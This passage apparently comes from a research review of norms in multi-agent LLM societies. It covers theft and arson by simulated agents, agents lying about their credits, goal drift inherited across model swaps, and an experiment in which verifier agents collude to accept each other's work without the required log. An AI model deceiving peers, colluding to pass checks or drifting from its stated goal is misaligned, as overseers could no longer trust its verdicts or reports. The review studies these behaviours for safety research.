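| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations (91%). The two Claude agents committed 3 in 8,168 actions. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, also committed only 3, so sharing a model did not make the Gemini agents behave alike.

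The Claude agents committed three violations in the whole run, all by Kade against Flora. Flora had been burning buildings since at least the fourth day, and had burned Kade's home and the public library twice each. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora, telling it "You burned my home twice", and then stole from it twice.

The total of 237 does not match the 352 crimes in the company's account, and neither document explains the difference. The table is probably missing some arson. It lists 28 fires for Flora, while the paper's description of the Kade episode gives 56. By the tenth day Kade was accusing Flora of burning 27 buildings, and Flora burned 12 more on the twelfth day, which also suggests that 28 is too low. Using 56 would raise the total to 265, still 87 short of 352. Even if the other eight agents committed all the missing crimes, Flora and Mira would be responsible for 61% of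 the 352.

### What "normative drift" means

Akkil and colleagues use the term normative drift for the idea that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours' norms as well as its own model. As evidence, they compare each model's violation rate in the mixed world with its rate in a world populated only by that model.

| Model | Own world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
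| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Grok agents changed the most by far, breaking the rules about a tenth as often in mixed societies. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the restraining influence of a mostly law-abiding population. The Claude agents' violation rate rose slightly, from zero to about one in 2,700 actions.

Public accounts emphasise the small change for the worse. Emergence AI wrote that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" and that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, reported the 352 crimes and said that Claude agents had contributed to them. Their contribution, according to the paper's table, was two thefts and one threat, all by one agent. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived among the same neighbours and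 broke no rules in about 4,000 actions.

### Learning from neighbours or hitting back

Retaliation explains Kade's theft from Flora better than the idea that Kade had learned from its neighbours that theft was acceptable. If it had learned that, we would expect it to steal from other agents too, or to steal again later, and it did neither. The paper also calls the violations retaliatory.

Nobody in the Claude world burned down anyone's home, so that world could not show whether Claude agents retaliate. Similarly, a warehouse agent that lends truck space only to partners that lend back will seem unconditionally generous until a partner refuses.

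Retaliation could also produce the large drop in Grok's rate without any Grok agent adopting a new norm. Suppose an agent commits unprovoked violations at rate *b* and answers each violation against it with probability *r*. In a world where everyone behaves this way, an average agent suffers as many violations as it commits, so its overall rate *v* satisfies

*v* = *b* + *rv*, which gives *v* = *b*/(1 − *r*).

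If *b* is 0.46% and *r* is 0.9, the rate is 4.6%. The same agent's rate falls to 0.46% among neighbours that never attack it, which is about the rate of the Grok agents in the mixed world. The first 90 minutes of the Grok world are consistent with this. Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back. Flora then threatened Anchor and stole from it, and Anchor threatened Flora.

The calculation is only an illustration, because the mixed world contained two very aggressive agents, Flora and Mira. If they often attacked the Grok agents, retaliation at this rate would have produced far more than ten Grok violations. The published tables don't identify the victims, but Akkil and colleagues released the action logs, so a researcher could check how often each Grok agent was attacked and how it responded.

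Under both explanations, an agent's neighbours affect its behaviour, and a safety test of one model in isolation would miss that effect. But once the aggressor is gone, an agent that was only retaliating should stop, while one that has learned to steal may continue.

### What a single run can support

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report that its general character stayed the same, but all the figures come from one representative run per world. They make no causal claims about the models. With two or three agents per model, the rates depend heavily on individual agents. Without Flora, the Gemini agents' rate in the mixed world would be about 2.8% instead of 4.2%. The two GPT-5-mini agents together took only about 1,000 actions, so a single violation accounts for the difference between 0.4% and 0.5%.

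Part of the fall from 4.6% to 0.4% could also come from a change in the roles Grok agents filled. In the Grok world they filled all ten, including Anchor, whose instructions call for manufacturing conflict and suggest physical confrontations. In the mixed world they filled only three less combative roles: scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because Kade's violation rate was 0.07% on Claude and 3.6% on Grok. But the Grok version of Kade was in the all-Grok world, so its neighbours were different as well as its model.

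The agents also lived for different lengths of time. Each Claude agent in the mixed world took more than 4,000 actions, while the three Grok agents took 2,277 in total. Agents that died early had less time to be provoked or to change, and they may have missed Flora's worst attacks late in the run.

Deaths also affect how to interpret the mixed world's crime count, which rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, and they treat this pattern as their main evidence for normative drift. Emergence AI's account gives the simpler explanation that the count levelled off when seven agents died. Kade and Lovely were among the three survivors, so at least one of Flora and Mira died. The count would have risen more slowly even if no survivor's behaviour had changed.

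A stronger test would rotate the four models among the ten roles and repeat each arrangement many times. Another useful test would put one Claude agent among nine Gemini agents, and one Gemini agent among nine Claude agents. The experiment mostly used cheaper models to limit the cost of running ten agents for two weeks, and the companies' larger models may behave differently.

### The world with no crime had the most confirmed lies

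Punches and thefts are easy to count because agents need a special tool for each. Agents lie in ordinary speech, so Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five worlds and flag possible deception. They then checked the flagged statements against records of credits, votes and actions.

| World | Confirmed | Not deception | Impossible to check | All flagged |
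|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 from declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a typical lie, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it a credit, when the records showed that it still had some. The 11 statements counted separately in the Claude world came from experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react.

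These lies directly threaten a norm of helping neighbours in need, because agents following it must be able to tell who is in need. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts in their description of the set-up, but the prompt text they published does not forbid lying, and their audit treats deception as breaking no explicit rule.

The Claude world had the most confirmed lies partly because ten agents lived there for the full 15 days. That is 150 agent-days, with one confirmed lie for every eight agent-days. The Grok agents died in about four days and told four lies, or one for every ten agent-days, which is nearly the same rate. A lie told to five neighbours also counted as five lies, and the 29 flagged statements in the Claude world came from only about six episodes.

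In the mixed world, none of the confirmed lies came from a Claude agent. The four Claude statements that the classifier flagged were open offers of credits for votes. This is weak evidence that the Claude agents were more honest in mixed company, because at the Claude world's rate of about six episodes among ten agents, two agents would be expected to produce only about one. The paper reports twelve confirmed lies in the mixed world, ten of them from Gemini agents, but it also reports that all three flagged Grok statements were confirmed. That makes 13, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

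Some of the unconfirmed flags were truthful complaints about theft and arson that the classifier had mistaken for fabrications. A group that relied on a model to monitor norms, and punished the agents that the model flagged, could end up punishing those who report violations.

### Sharing a lake

Fishing games test cooperation in a much simpler setting. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives five agents a shared lake containing 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the population collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain. The game lasts 12 months.

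Each month, the group can catch half the fish in the lake without reducing next month's stock, because the remaining fish double. From a full lake of 100 tons, the group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a later study of shared resources, notes in its summary of GovSim that most groups of language-model agents fail to preserve the fish.

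Two teams repeated the original experiments. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the results and found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, also reproduced the main results, and then put different models in the same group.

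They combined DeepSeek-V3, whose single-model groups always preserved the lake's fish stock, with GPT-4o-mini, whose groups emptied the lake in the first month. In their published dialogue, each DeepSeek agent began by catching 10 tons and the GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20. The second column below shows how much fish would be in the lake at the start of the second month if every agent began with a given catch.

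| Group | Expected stock in month 2 | Average months survived | Average total catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek | 100 tons | 12.0 | 119.4 tons |
| 4 DeepSeek, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 80 tons | 12.0 | 95.9 tons |
| 3 DeepSeek, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 60 tons | 6.3 | 43.1 tons |
| 2 DeepSeek, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 40 tons | 1.0 | 24.0 tons |
| 1 DeepSeek, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 20 tons | 1.3 | 23.6 tons |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 0 tons | 1.0 | 20.0 tons |

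The group lasted the full year with one GPT-4o-mini agent and collapsed almost immediately with three or more. The three runs with two such agents varied widely, lasting 3, 4 and 12 months (6.3 on average).

The published dialogue shows how one group recovered. After the first month, the DeepSeek agents pointed out that the GPT-4o-mini agent, Luke, had caught twice as much as everyone else, and proposed a limit of 10 tons each. Luke agreed and caught 10 tons the next month. Curvo and colleagues conclude that stronger models can influence weaker ones to cooperate.

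Yet the agreed limit would not have saved the lake. A DeepSeek agent justified it by saying that if everyone caught 10 tons, 50 tons would remain and double to 100. That is true of a full lake, but this one had only 80 tons left:

1. In month 2, the group catches 50 of the 80 tons. The remaining 30 double to 60.
2. In month 3, it catches 50 of the 60 tons. The remaining 10 double to 20.
3. In month 4, the agents want 50 tons, but there are only 20.

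In the second month, one DeepSeek agent caught only 6 tons. Curvo and colleagues found that the stronger agents generally reduced their catch when the lake was in danger, so the group survived because some members did more than the norm required. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted an average of 3.7 months, close to the calculated figure for a group that sticks to 10 tons, although groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo agents preserve the lake perfectly. A rule that works in a single-model group may fail in a mixed one if the members don't adjust it to the damage already done.

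Luke's change of behaviour is good evidence that the conversation mattered, but much weaker evidence that a stronger model was necessary. Five GPT-4o-mini agents empty the lake before their first discussion, so we never see whether they could have corrected one another. They might have, since such groups lasted all 12 months with a perfect score when Curvo and colleagues added a sentence telling each agent how much everyone could take before next month's stock would fall. The original failure seems to have come more from not calculating this limit than from unwillingness to cooperate.

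These results come from about three runs per mixture, using models released in 2024. They don't show the effect of a single agent that understands the limit but ignores it.

### Norms that groups write for themselves

In GovSim, the agents know exactly how the lake recovers. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a fishing game that hides this information, so agents have to learn the consequences of their fishing from what happens. Each of the ten agents chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Its catch is proportional to its effort multiplied by the amount of fish in the lake, and it needs a fixed amount of fish each round to survive. Agents see how hard others fish and how well they do, and can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. At the end of each round, every agent proposes a rule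 in plain words and the group votes on which to adopt.

If *R* is the stock left after fishing, *K* the most the lake can hold and *r* the growth rate, the stock grows by

*rR*(1 − *R*/*K*).

The fish stock grows fastest when the lake is half full, at *rK*/4 per round. With *K* = 300, that is 45 units in the rich version (*r* = 0.6) and 15 in the harsh version (*r* = 0.2). A run ends when the stock runs out or an agent starves, so fishing too little can also end a society.

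Gupta and colleagues compared seven models in societies that each used a single model. They ran each condition ten times and stopped each run after 50 rounds. In the rich version, DeepSeek-R1 societies survived significantly longer than all the others, often reaching the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o societies typically lasted about 30 rounds. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival, and whether agents began with selfish or altruistic instructions explained only 2%. In the harsh version, the choice of model explained 6%.

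The rules in two of the societies suggest how mixing models could cause trouble. Both began with an effort of 1.0, the maximum. By round 10 the DeepSeek-R1 society had settled on 0.6, while the GPT-4o society still allowed up to 0.9, which catches 50% more from the same lake. The GPT-4o society did not reach 0.6 until round 30. If agents on the two models shared a lake, they would probably propose different limits and disagree about whom to punish. No one has run this experiment. The "mixed" populations that Gupta and colleagues report combine selfish and altruistic agents on the same model.

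The norms agents held at the end also clustered by provider. Only Meta and OpenAI supplied more than one of the seven models, so the clustering is only weak evidence that a company's next model will keep its predecessor's norms.

Voting on a shared rule helped some models more than others. When Gupta and colleagues stopped agents from learning from others' results but kept the vote, GPT-4o societies lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Agents on a new model could therefore inherit a written rule and the procedure for revising it, and still manage the resource much worse than the agents they replaced.

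## Changing the model while the agent keeps its memory

None of the fishing societies changed models partway through. When an operator swaps the model behind a working agent, the new model continues from a history that another model wrote. Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict on how the new model then behaves. In one, new models inherited a full record of past conduct and took up their predecessors' habits. In the other, models inherited only a few stated principles and brief notes, and they behaved differently under pressure even though their memories and rules were identical.

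### How a new model picks up old habits

Choi and colleagues tested agents on three kinds of task, each split into sessions, with later sessions depending on earlier ones. In the shopping task, an agent buys six compatible products from a single budget, one per session. In the travel task, it plans trips for several travellers in turn, and a later traveller may want to join an earlier one's dinner. In the search task, it answers a series of questions that build up to a harder one.

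Choi and colleagues swapped the model once in each run, after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions. The new model received the full transcript of the earlier sessions, including the old model's reasoning. They tested three pairs of models, swapping each in both directions: Qwen3.5-4B with the larger Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.5-27B with Gemma-4-31B.

To measure habits, they counted features of the transcripts with fixed rules. One such feature is the length of a search query in the shopping task. With its own history, the 4B model uses 3.82 words per query on average, and the 27B model uses 8.18. When the 27B model took over from the 4B model, its queries averaged about 4.47 words. By the formula given earlier, the shift is

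(4.47 − 8.18) / (3.82 − 8.18) = 0.85.

When the larger model replaced the 4B model, it moved 85% of the way from its own habit to its predecessor's. In the opposite swap, the 4B model moved 94% of the way and used about 7.9 words per query. Choi and colleagues call this behaviour transfer.

The shift in query length was typical. When the 27B model inherited the 4B model's shopping history, 20 of the 21 habits that measurably shifted ended up closer to the 4B model's usual behaviour than to its own. For example, it mentioned the budget and checked its work less often. Some transferred habits had no obvious benefit. The 27B model normally repeats an identical search in 48% of shopping sessions, and the 4B model in only 8%. After inheriting the 27B model's history, the 4B model did so in about 38%.

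Habits also transferred between models of similar capability. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma each moved most of the way towards the other's query length. Transfer was weaker in the search task, where long documents fill the history and the harness regularly replaces older text with a summary. After the first summary, most of the agent's habits moved back towards the new model's own.

### The effect on performance

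An inherited history also changed how well the new model did its job. The table shows the percentage of sessions each Qwen model completed successfully after the swap.

| Task | 4B, own history | 4B, 27B's history | 27B, own history | 27B, 4B's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 12.9% | 47.5% | 62.1% | 28.7% |
| Travel | 14.4% | 26.1% | 51.8% | 28.5% |
| Search | 9.4% | 12.3% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

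In the shopping task, the small model working from the large model's history did much better than the large model working from the small model's. Across all the pairs and tasks, the change in the new model's score had a correlation of 0.93 with the gap between the two models' usual scores.

Inherited mistakes explain some of this. If the old model bought the wrong product, the new model has to find something that fits it. Choi and colleagues looked separately at runs where the two histories had the same successes and failures in every session before the swap. The correlation was still 0.91, but the effects were smaller. In the 45 of 150 shopping sequences that met this condition, the 27B model lost 14.5 points instead of 33.4. Even these matched histories can differ in which wrong product the agent bought or how much money it had left, so the correlation doesn't prove that the old habits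 caused the remaining loss.

Choi and colleagues left out the major commercial models because these do not expose their raw reasoning. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found that direction mattered in a similar way when they swapped Claude and GPT models partway through fixing a software bug. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over from the weaker Haiku 4.5, it recovered 47% of the difference between their usual success rates with the full transcript and 64% with only the edited files. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from the weaker Luna, it recovered 36% with the transcript and 84% with only the files. Weaker models that took over from stronger ones did worse without the transcript. Ganz and colleagues measured success and cost but not habits, so their results support the effect on performance more than the explanation for it.

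### Choosing which history to summarise

Choi and colleagues tried two ways of weakening behaviour transfer. In the first, they deleted the old model's reasoning but kept its actions and their results. In the second, they kept the user's original request and replaced the rest of each session with a summary, always written by Qwen3.5-27B. Of the 21 shopping habits, only 6 ended up closer to the 4B model's when the 27B model took over a history without reasoning, and 7 when it took over summaries. With summaries, the 27B model's queries averaged about 6.2 words, a shift of 0.46.

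Summaries reduced transfer, but they helped the 27B model and hurt the 4B model. Averaged over the three tasks, the 27B model scored 23.7% after taking over from the 4B model with the full history, and 29.9% with summaries. When the 4B model took over from the 27B model, it scored 28.6% with the full history but 14.7% with summaries, not much above the 12.2% it scored with its own history. The 4B model had evidently benefited from details or examples that the summaries left out.

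Their method for agents that change models repeatedly, called DASH, uses this difference. Suppose an agent starts on a weak model, moves to a strong one, and then goes through both again:

1. At the first move to the strong model, the harness summarises the weak model's sessions.
2. At the move back to the weak model, it passes everything on unchanged, so the weak model can read the strong model's sessions in full.
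3. At the second move to the strong model, it summarises only the weak model's latest sessions. The strong model's earlier sessions stay in full.

DASH scored higher than passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of model pair, task and starting model. It beat a simpler method, which summarises everything each time the agent switches to the strong model, in 11 of the 16, usually by a small margin.

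DASH preserves the habits of whichever model does the tasks better, which is a poor way to preserve a group's norm. Suppose warehouse agent C ran on a weak model while the group settled on stamping shipments with M. If C then moved to a stronger model, DASH would replace the record of those shipments with a summary that might leave out the M.

### The same persona and memory on three models

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether an agent's files are enough to keep its behavior the same on a new model. They wrote a persona for a "compliance-aware enterprise assistant" with four principles, such as treating rules as non-negotiable, and three short memories of the agent resisting pressure to cut corners. In one memory, a manager asks it to skip a verification step, and it declines and explains the requirement. They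 gave this text to three open-weight models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Each run had three turns. The agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then faced a workplace scenario with several options, only some of which complied with the rules. Finally, a follow-up message challenged its decision. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the agent's answer after the challenge still complied.

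The 12 scenarios each came from a different regulated domain. Each scenario had a version for each of four kinds of pressure, with and without an explicit order to comply, which makes 96 versions. Running each version five times with each of three models in each of four conditions gives 5,760 runs. One condition removed the persona and memories but kept the scenario's rules.

| Model | Complied with persona and memories | Complied without them |
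|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% |

Giving all three models the same persona and memories did not bring their compliance rates closer together. The rates spanned 2.8 percentage points without the added text and 3.3 with it. The text raised Gemma's compliance by nearly 6 points but did not significantly change the other two models' rates. Gemma's gain was largest, at 10 points, when someone argued that the rule did not really apply.

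The differences between models were small. Gemma complied 3.3 points more often than GLM (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2) and 2.5 points more often than DeepSeek (0.1 to 5.3). GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and it is unclear whether either of Gemma's leads would be statistically significant after a strict correction. There is stronger evidence that the same text affects some models more than others.

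All three models stated a strong commitment to following policy in every run, with or without the persona, so an operator who asked a swapped agent about its principles would have found no difference between the models. A more specific question might have revealed a difference, but Kang and colleagues asked only a general one. They also tried telling the agent that its model had changed but its values had not, and this had no significant effect on compliance.

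### A record of conduct and a statement of rules

The two experiments gave models different material. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the new model inherited many worked examples of another model's behavior and had no instructions about query length. Kang and colleagues supplied principles and three brief memories they had written themselves. No model in their experiment replaced another, so there was no predecessor's behavior to copy.

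The two studies also measured different quantities. Choi and colleagues' shift of 0.85 means that an inherited record closed 85% of the gap between two models. Kang and colleagues' 3.3 points is the gap that remained between two models given the same short text. A long record could therefore strongly shape a new model even if a short statement leaves much of its conduct to its own weights.

A real agent usually inherits both, and they can conflict. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated stock trader. Its system prompt told it to maximise profit, while messages from others urged it to favour companies with low emissions. If the trader has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the share invested against its goal. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models almost never did when working alone.

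Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over after 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. The instruction to maximise profit was still in the prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had both stayed on course alone, but they now followed GPT-4o-mini's drift despite the instruction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

The result is harder to interpret because the old model had left a portfolio as well as a transcript. In a related test, several new models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. That could reflect reluctance to undo earlier decisions more than imitation of the old model. But another experiment shows that a record of past actions can override a rule even when the model stays the same. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the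 system prompt so that the goal was to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length usually adopted it.

Suppose warehouse agent C has a rule in its prompt to lend truck space to anyone in need, but its transcript shows the old model refusing 30 times. If the new model is one like Qwen3-235B, C might continue to refuse. Deleting the transcript might lead C to lend, but it would also erase the record of which partners had lent to C, which a reciprocal agent needs.

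### What a note leaves out

A new model that inherits notes instead of a transcript depends on what the note-taker understood and wrote down. Goyal and Ray measured how this affects factual recall in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When each model answered questions from the other's notes instead of its own, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points and the other's fell by 13.3. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's 64.5%.

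Records with fixed fields transferred almost perfectly. If a warehouse's memory has a field called "stamp letter", a new model can find M there no matter which model filled it in. But a fixed format can hold only what its designer anticipated, and a designer can anticipate the letter on a stamp much more easily than an unwritten practice of forgiving one refusal but not two.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how well agents pass on knowledge that takes several attempts to work out. Agents played text-based worlds with hidden rules, for up to eight "lives" per world. In one condition, a single agent kept its whole history, while in another, a new agent running the same model played each life and inherited only a note of up to 300 characters. Every world's rules fitted into 300 characters, but the chain of agents still lost 19% to 48% of what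 the single agent gained from its history, depending on the model.

Passing the full record from agent to agent caused no loss, so the loss came from the notes. Most of it came from summarising summaries. When each note-taker could read the record of all the earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest.

A convention like M is visible in a single successful shipment, so a short note should be enough to preserve it. A reciprocal lending norm may take many meetings to recognise, because an agent has to see what happened after someone refused. If a company updates its agents' model every few months and keeps only a summary of the last summary, the lending norm is probably at much greater risk than M. This is a prediction, because Liu tested puzzles played by one agent at a time.

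Notes can also preserve a false accusation without the evidence against it. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents on models from several companies work together. During a game about finding saboteurs, a technical failure led the group to vote out an agent called Claude Code. An administrator explained the failure the next day, but one agent later recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". A new model that inherited only that note would have reason to distrust Claude Code and no way to learn that the accusation was wrong.

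### From one agent to a group

Choi and colleagues and Kang and colleagues tested single agents, and neither measured a social norm. When a shopping agent used longer queries, nobody else was affected or responded. Anagnou and Salge allow that a regularity can remain a norm after a group stops actively maintaining it, as when a person follows an internalised norm while alone, but the group must have maintained it at some point. If C's new model stamps M only because C did so in the old transcript, the old norm could count as persisting, because the warehouses once held each other to it. Short queries don't meet this condition, because no group ever held the 4B model to them.

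The single-agent results may underestimate how well a convention survives when only C changes models, because its partners would still stamp M. But if the partners had just moved to Q, C's record could hinder it, because the new model might keep stamping M longer than an agent with no history would.

It is also unclear how long inherited habits last. A shopping sequence has six sessions, so at most five remained after a swap, and Choi and colleagues did not report whether the transfer faded across those sessions. In a longer run, the new model's own actions would fill more of the record. If it had begun by imitating its predecessor, those actions might keep the old habit going.

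There appears to be no published experiment that swaps the model behind an agent in a running group and tests whether the group's norm survives. A few studies come close:

- *TeamTR* (2026) replaced one of three agents while a team was learning to solve problems together. The replacement ran on a larger model, but the team's accuracy on a mathematics test immediately fell by 18% and then gradually recovered. Training the new agent on examples of the team's conversations before it joined largely prevented the drop.
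- *Agents that Matter* (2026) changed the model behind one member of a team to estimate how much that member contributed to the team's score.
- *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) put agents with the same persona and rule files on four different models in a social network for AI agents, but ran them side by side instead of changing any agent's model.
- Anthropic moved an agent that runs a small shop from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It changed the agent's instructions as well, so the effect of the model cannot be separated out.

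*TeamTR* provides the most relevant evidence. It reports that a stronger replacement initially made the team worse, probably because the other two agents had adapted to the one they lost. But those agents had adapted through changes to their weights during training, whereas deployed agents mostly adapt through what they write in memory. The team's score on mathematics problems also doesn't show whether it had a norm before the replacement.

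## Replacing a participant with a newcomer that has no memory

A newcomer starts with no memory, unlike a new model that inherits its predecessor's, so it can learn the group's practice only from the remaining members or from something they have written down. Psychologists studied this kind of replacement in people long before anyone tried it with language models.

### Arbitrary traditions in human groups

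In 1961, Jacobs and Campbell seated people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but a still light seems to drift in the dark, and people who weren't influenced by others estimated about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted collaborators who said 15 or 16 inches, then replaced them one at a time with ordinary participants. The estimates soon fell back towards 4 inches. Each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people already in the room, and the next newcomer learned from those lower guesses.

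MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that this tradition had been too extreme and too narrow to last. In their version, the collaborators spread their estimates over a wider range, centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. Each four-person group replaced one member per generation. The table starts after the last collaborator had left, so none of the newcomers in it had met one.

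| Generation | Taught 9–15 inches: newcomer's estimates in range | Group median | Taught 15–21 inches: newcomer's estimates in range | Group median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 11.2 in | 55% | 16.5 in |
| 4 | 70% | 9.5 in | 5% | 7.7 in |
| 8 | 25% | 7.5 in | 0% | 6.0 in |

Groups that never had a collaborator settled at about 4.5 inches. Judging by the medians, the gap to that level shrank by about 11% per replacement in the moderate groups and 26% in the extreme ones. These rates are rough because each kind had only two groups.

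A tradition can last much longer if newcomers have no reason to prefer an alternative. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which groups of three had to, without talking, choose numbers that added up to a target. Groups that started with a complicated procedure had moved to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it for all 11 generations, although other procedures were just as easy.

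### A shortcut that two agents share

Cahyono ran the closest equivalent with language-model agents. Two agents each check a piece of code, then judge whether the other did its check correctly. The rule lets an agent accept the other's work only based on the complete log. But the logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. Each correct verdict gives both agents 10 points, and accepting is usually correct. After some rewarded episodes, the agents in many pairs begin to accept each other's work based on a short summary.

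Cahyono calls this collusion and treats it as established once both agents have accepted in two episodes. The software saved the pair's full history at that point, which produced 45 histories, 15 each from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It then resumed each history several times, usually for five more episodes, changing one factor each time. To replace an agent with a newcomer, it wiped the agent's memory but kept its name, and it told neither agent about the change.

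When no agent was replaced, the practice continued after the reward stopped. When the agents weren't told of this, both accepted in 78% of episodes on GPT-6-Luna and in all episodes on the other two models. Telling them lowered GPT-6-Luna's figure to 56% but barely affected the others. In pairs that had never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted.

### Without the reward, only the remaining agent kept the practice

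The next table shows how often each agent accepted after the reward stopped and a newcomer on the same model replaced its partner.

| Model | Remaining agent, with its old partner | Remaining agent, with a newcomer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 88% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini | 100% | 56% | 0% |

The shared practice ended immediately, since no pair accepted together after the replacement, but the remaining agent kept accepting in most of its verdicts. In a further test, the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent received a notice that its partner was new and remembered nothing. It still accepted 73% of the time, and none of its stated reasons mentioned the replacement.

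An agent can keep this practice alone because, while the reward is in effect, accepting good work earns it 10 points whatever its partner decides. By contrast, a warehouse agent that stamps M loses points if its partner stamps Q, and one that lends truck space loses out if its partner never lends back. The shortcut is therefore neither a convention like the stamp nor a cooperative norm like the lending, and its survival in one agent is weak evidence that such norms would survive in the same way.

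Cahyono suggests that the agents have learned to regard a summary as enough evidence, whoever their partner is. A small test with GPT-6-Luna supports this. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, agents could protect their partner from a 10-point loss by lying, but none did in 60 answers. Still, the partner had some influence. On GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, the remaining agent accepted less often with a newcomer than with its old partner in 12 of 15 histories.

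The newcomers' complete refusal is less surprising than it looks, because their prompt included a rule to reject without the full log, whereas MacNeil and Sherif's newcomers had no rule about how far a light should move. The game also stopped reviewing verdicts when it stopped paying, so newcomers had little to learn from except two short messages per episode. Newcomers should more easily pick up a practice they can see directly, such as the letter on a shipment.

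### With the reward, the practice re-formed across models

While the reward continued, newcomers rejected at first and then learned to accept. On GPT-6-Luna, the practice re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. On Gemini, it re-formed in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 with two fresh agents. On DeepSeek, all 15 pairs formed it in both conditions.

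Much of this advantage comes from needing to persuade only one agent. In fresh GPT-6-Luna pairs, each agent accepted 31% of the time, and both accepted in 12% of episodes. After a replacement, the remaining agent accepted 75% of the time. If the newcomer had still accepted 31% of the time, independently of its partner, both would have accepted in about 23% of episodes. Both actually accepted in 33%, so roughly half the increase from 12% can be explained without any change in the newcomer's acceptance rate.

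Cahyono then repeated the replacement with a newcomer on a different model. The practice re-formed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 for two fresh agents on the same mix of models.

| Remaining agent | Newcomer | Re-formed after replacement | Formed with both fresh | Newcomer accepted | Same model accepted in a fresh pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 75% | 74% |
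| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 40% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 57% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 68% | 44% |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 33% | 21% |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 78% | 77% |

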